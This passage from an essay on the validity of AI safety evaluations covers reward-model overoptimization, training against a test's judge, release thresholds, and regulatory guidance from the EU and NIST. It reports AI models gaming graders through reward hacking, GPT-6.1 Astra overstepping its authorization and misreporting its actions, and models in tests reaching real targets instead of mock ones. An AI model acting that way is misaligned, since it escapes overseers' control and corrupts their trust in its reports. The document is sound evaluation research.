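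No study had high external validity. The majority verdict was "caution" for 24 of the 25 pairs and "insufficient" for the other. The raters' kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.24, partly because 79% of all their ratings were "caution". Their disagreement has little effect on the finding about external validity, since only 2 of the 75 individual ratings of it were "reasonable". But with nearly all the verdicts the same, the scale does little to separate the better studies from the worse ones. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

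Uuk and colleagues left out criterion validity, which includes prediction, because there is no established standard against which to check a test of the properties being tested. They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", and stress that this describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the event is.

They also suggest that responsible research may limit external validity. To find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet and resist deletion, researchers would have to give it a real chance to do so. Anthropic's three incidents illustrate this concern, because models that were supposed to attack only mock targets reached real ones. If such a limit exists, a lack of realistic evidence is no reason to think that a model lacks the dangerous ability.

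The ceiling depends on how well researchers can imitate the real world. Williams and colleagues faced the same problem with coding agents, since an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage they wanted to forecast. They had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and a third try to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the simulation passed for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. These were ordinary coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with plenty of records to imitate. There are few such records of a model breaking into a hospital's network or copying itself to a stranger's server, so any simulation of how the people affected would react would be guesswork.

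## What happens when the score is used for training, release and regulation

So far, the company has only tested a finished model. Once it trains the next model to raise the score, or makes a release depend on that score, the score starts to affect the model it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* connects this to Goodhart's law, an observation from economic policy that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

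### Training on the test's own judge

Suppose the company trains its model with the same 400 prompts and the same judge that it uses for the test:

1. The model writes several replies to each prompt.
2. The judge passes or fails each reply.
3. A training program makes replies like the passes more likely and replies like the failures less likely.
4. The company repeats this until few replies fail, then reports the new score.

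The company's judge passes harmful replies that open with a polite refusal, so step 3 rewards them as much as real refusals. Before training, the specialists counted 72 harmful replies, 40 of which opened this way. Suppose training turns 12 of the other 32 into real refusals and teaches the model to open the remaining 20 with a polite refusal. The judge now passes all 400 replies, so the score rises from 92% to 100%. The share that the specialists would count as harmless rises only from 82% to 85%.

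The company can no longer use the judge's known error rates to correct the score either. The judge used to flag 32 of 72 harmful replies, and now it flags none of 60. Because it flags nothing, the correction formula returns a harmful rate of zero.

If training and the test share only the prompts, the model may learn good answers to those 400 requests without learning to decline similar ones. If they share only the definition, that problem doesn't arise, but the model learns the definition's flaws. It will still help stalkers, and it may stop giving needle clinics safety advice, because the company's rule gives no credit for a useful answer.

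### How far a grader can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the gap between grader and target in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model that scores replies for use in training. The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, so they didn't have to collect human grades at every step. They used about 100,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of replies to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized replies against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

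One of their methods was to generate n replies and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. As n grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell. A simple formula fitted the gold score's change:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the replies from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 replies improves the gold score by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with the best of about 147 and drops to 0.81 with the best of 10,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely learned to predict the gold model.

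The researchers could measure the gap exactly because they defined the gold model's preferences as correct, so the experiment can't show whether those preferences were good. People's grades may also be harder for a model to imitate than another model's grades, which would make the gap wider in practice.

### When a higher score is the aim

A developer can reply that raising the score is the purpose of training. The company wrote its rule because it wants a model that follows it, just as a driving school reasonably teaches what the examiner checks. This reply is stronger for an assigned criterion than for most others, because if harmlessness means meeting the rule, training a model to meet it makes the model more harmless in that sense.

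But the reply defends training towards the rule, and the company trained towards one judge's verdicts on 400 prompts. To separate the two, it needs prompts and graders that played no part in training. Suppose it gets these results:

| Prompts | Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Training judge | 92% | 100% |
| Used in training | Specialists | 82% | 85% |
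| New | Training judge | 92% | 98% |
| New | Specialists | 82% | 83% |

The judge's score holds up well on new prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have exposed the problem. The specialists find a one-point gain, which is within sampling error for 400 prompts. If the model had learned the rule, the last row would have risen about as much as the third. The specialists should grade old and new replies in random order, without knowing which are which.

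OpenAI's study of simulated deployment found a similar pattern, in which unsafe replies about non-violent crime disappeared from the company's safety test but barely declined in real use. Fitting a model to the test would produce this pattern, but the figures alone can't show that training caused it. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against inferring the mechanism from the observed pattern.

Public bodies have begun to support tests that developers cannot train on. Scale AI and a centre at NIST built DualChem, a 600-question test about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale kept the questions private because models overfit to widely distributed tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that runs models on data that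 developers cannot train on. Both measures keep the test questions out of training, but a developer could still train against a judge that makes the same mistakes as the hidden test's grader. Experts also still had to decide how severe each DualChem question was.

### Thresholds for release

Suppose the company wants to release only models that meet the rule at least 95% of the time, so it requires a score of at least 95%. Even with a perfect judge, if the test has 400 prompts, the company will sometimes release a model whose true rate is 94% and reject one whose true rate is 96%.

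| Pass mark | Prompts | 94% model wrongly approved | 96% model wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 23% | 13% |
| 97% | 400 | under 1% | 81% |
| 95% | 4,000 | under 1% | under 1% |

Raising the pass mark lets fewer bad models through but holds back more good ones. How many good models the company should hold back to stop one bad one depends on the consequences of the failures, so the pass mark has to be assigned, just like the definition of the criterion.

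More prompts reduce both mistakes, but only if the judge is sound. The company's original judge flags 44% of harmful replies. If 10% of a model's replies are harmful, it flags about 4.4% of all replies, which is under the limit. The test wrongly approves this model about 75% of the time with 400 prompts and about 96% of the time with 4,000.

Repeated attempts add to the problem. If the company trains ten versions that all have a true rate of 94%, and tests each on 400 fresh prompts with a perfect judge, the chance that at least one scores 95% or higher is about 93%. A reader who sees only the best score cannot tell how many versions were tested, so the company should publish that number or retest the best-scoring version on new prompts before releasing it.

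### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because internal tests had found that it fell short on safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, or for how it tells users about the work it has done. The model also showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up on hard tasks, and that it tried to use external tools even when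 this could create safety risks.

These accounts give the direction of the results but omit the details needed to check them: the test names, number of tasks, failure rates, pass marks, who or what graded the model, how often the grader was wrong, and what OpenAI counted as deceptive. A log can show that a model's report of its actions was false, but not that the model meant to deceive.

"Didn't quite" suggests that the model was near the threshold, where measurement error matters most. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI correctly held back a dangerous model or wrongly refused an acceptable one. The decision is still some evidence that the tests influence releases, since OpenAI gave up a launch just before its developer conference. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published the previous model's scores on the same tests.

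GPT-6.1 Astra's next evaluation result may be harder to interpret than this one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the rewards come from the graders that failed it, a later pass could mean that the model stays within its authorization or that it has learned what those graders detect. OpenAI could resolve much of this ambiguity by keeping some tasks and one independent grader out of training. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, but a verifier who only reran OpenAI's tests would repeat any mistake in the graders.

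### What official documents require

The European Union has the most explicit official standard, in the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must conduct model evaluations "with high scientific and technical rigour", ensuring three things:

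- Internal validity: results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them.
- External validity: results are calibrated well enough to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".
- Reproducibility: the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them.

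Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these three for EU evaluations, along with a fourth, portability. Neither the glossary nor the appendix on evaluations includes construct validity, which is whether a score captures the property it is named after. The glossary's examples of "methodological shortcomings" concern such things as sample size, statistical power, test data leaking into training, and agreement between annotators, although the phrase could be read to include construct validity. A company could handle everything in those examples correctly and still use a definition that omits stalking.

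The omission matters for words the Code itself defines. The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", without requiring that the model believe otherwise. A model that sincerely repeats a popular misconception could therefore count as deceptive under the Code but honest under the MASK benchmark. Two companies could report very different deception rates for the same model and both meet the standard of rigour.

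Some of the Code's other duties would help a regulator to examine how a score was produced. Companies must describe the principles that their model is meant to follow, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company's judge was wrong about 10% of replies, so five samples would have only a 41% chance of including an error. The EU's AI Office can ask for more samples. Before accepting a risk, companies must also add a safety margin that takes into account how accurate similar assessments have been, and they may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. But these duties concern large-scale risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they would hardly apply to a score for refusing burglary tips.

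The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten governmental members include the EU and the United States, fills several of the gaps in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network explicitly asks outside evaluators to establish construct validity.

| Check | EU Code's standard of rigour | International Network's guidance |
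|---|---|---|
| Definition and coverage | Not named | A precise definition, stated exclusions and a rationale for the tasks |
| Grading | Blinding and annotator agreement, as examples | Comparison of automated grades with human ones on a representative sample |
| Internal structure | Not named | Separate measurement of sub-components |
| Comparison with other tests | Not named | Comparison with existing evaluations of similar things |
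| Models built to have the property | Listed elsewhere in the Code as one possible method | Not among the steps for choosing a test |
| Behaviour in use | Required, as external validity | Test conditions close to real use, as far as practical |
| Effects of using the score | Not named | Not named; interpreting results is out of scope |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limits this guidance largely to tests of capability and explicitly excludes propensity evaluations and refusal testing, so the more complete list of checks doesn't officially apply to tests of harmlessness. Evaluators can still use it for such tests, and following its advice on comparing automated grades with human ones would have revealed the flaws in the company's judge.

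The Network built on NIST's draft AI 800-2, whose comment period closed on 31 March 2026. NIST calls the draft's practices preliminary and voluntary, and groups them into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The companion report, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. Its examples use 22 models and three benchmarks, all of which have answer keys. The methods in AI 800-3 would not reveal that the company's judge was faulty.

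A newer draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers AI systems more broadly. It starts with the organization's objectives, then moves to what to measure. Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies to ask whether they learned what they needed to know about the system in its intended use, rather than treat the framework as something to pass.

### Bad consequences and invalid tests

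Suppose the company's 95% rule leads its staff to train the model to decline every question about needles. Specialists confirm that the new model scores 96% under the company's definition, but the clinics lose a source of safety advice. Researchers in educational testing have long disagreed about whether an outcome like this makes a test invalid or only makes its use unwise.

W. James Popham argued in *Consequential Validity* (1997) that validity concerns the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. He thought the effects of using a test matter, but that including them in validity confuses them with accuracy. He would presumably call the 96% valid and the release rule a mistake. Lorrie Shepard argued in *The Centrality of Test Use and Consequences for Test Validity* (1997) that when people use a test for a purpose, validating it includes asking whether it serves that purpose.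 If the company uses the score to choose models that do less harm, the clinics' loss counts against the test's validity for that purpose. Messick also included consequences in validity, while Kane judged the interpretation and use of scores separately.

Both sides agree that the 100% score of the model trained on the faulty judge is wrong by the company's own definition. Using the score for training has therefore damaged the measurement.

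Judging a score's accuracy separately from its effects makes it clear that the evaluator has to fix a bad judge and whoever set the release rule has to fix a bad rule. It also stops a developer from dismissing an accurate but unwelcome result by pointing to its consequences. OpenAI's lost launch, for example, is no reason to doubt the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. But an evaluator may certify that a score is accurate while nobody takes responsibility for its effects. This is a particular risk with an assigned criterion, because whoever defined it was already deciding which effects to count.

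The company can resolve much of the dispute by writing down its claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The clinics' loss is direct evidence against the claim that releasing only models above 95% reduces harm, and the company would need that claim to defend its release policy to a regulator. The loss doesn't affect the claim that 96% of replies meet the company's rule.
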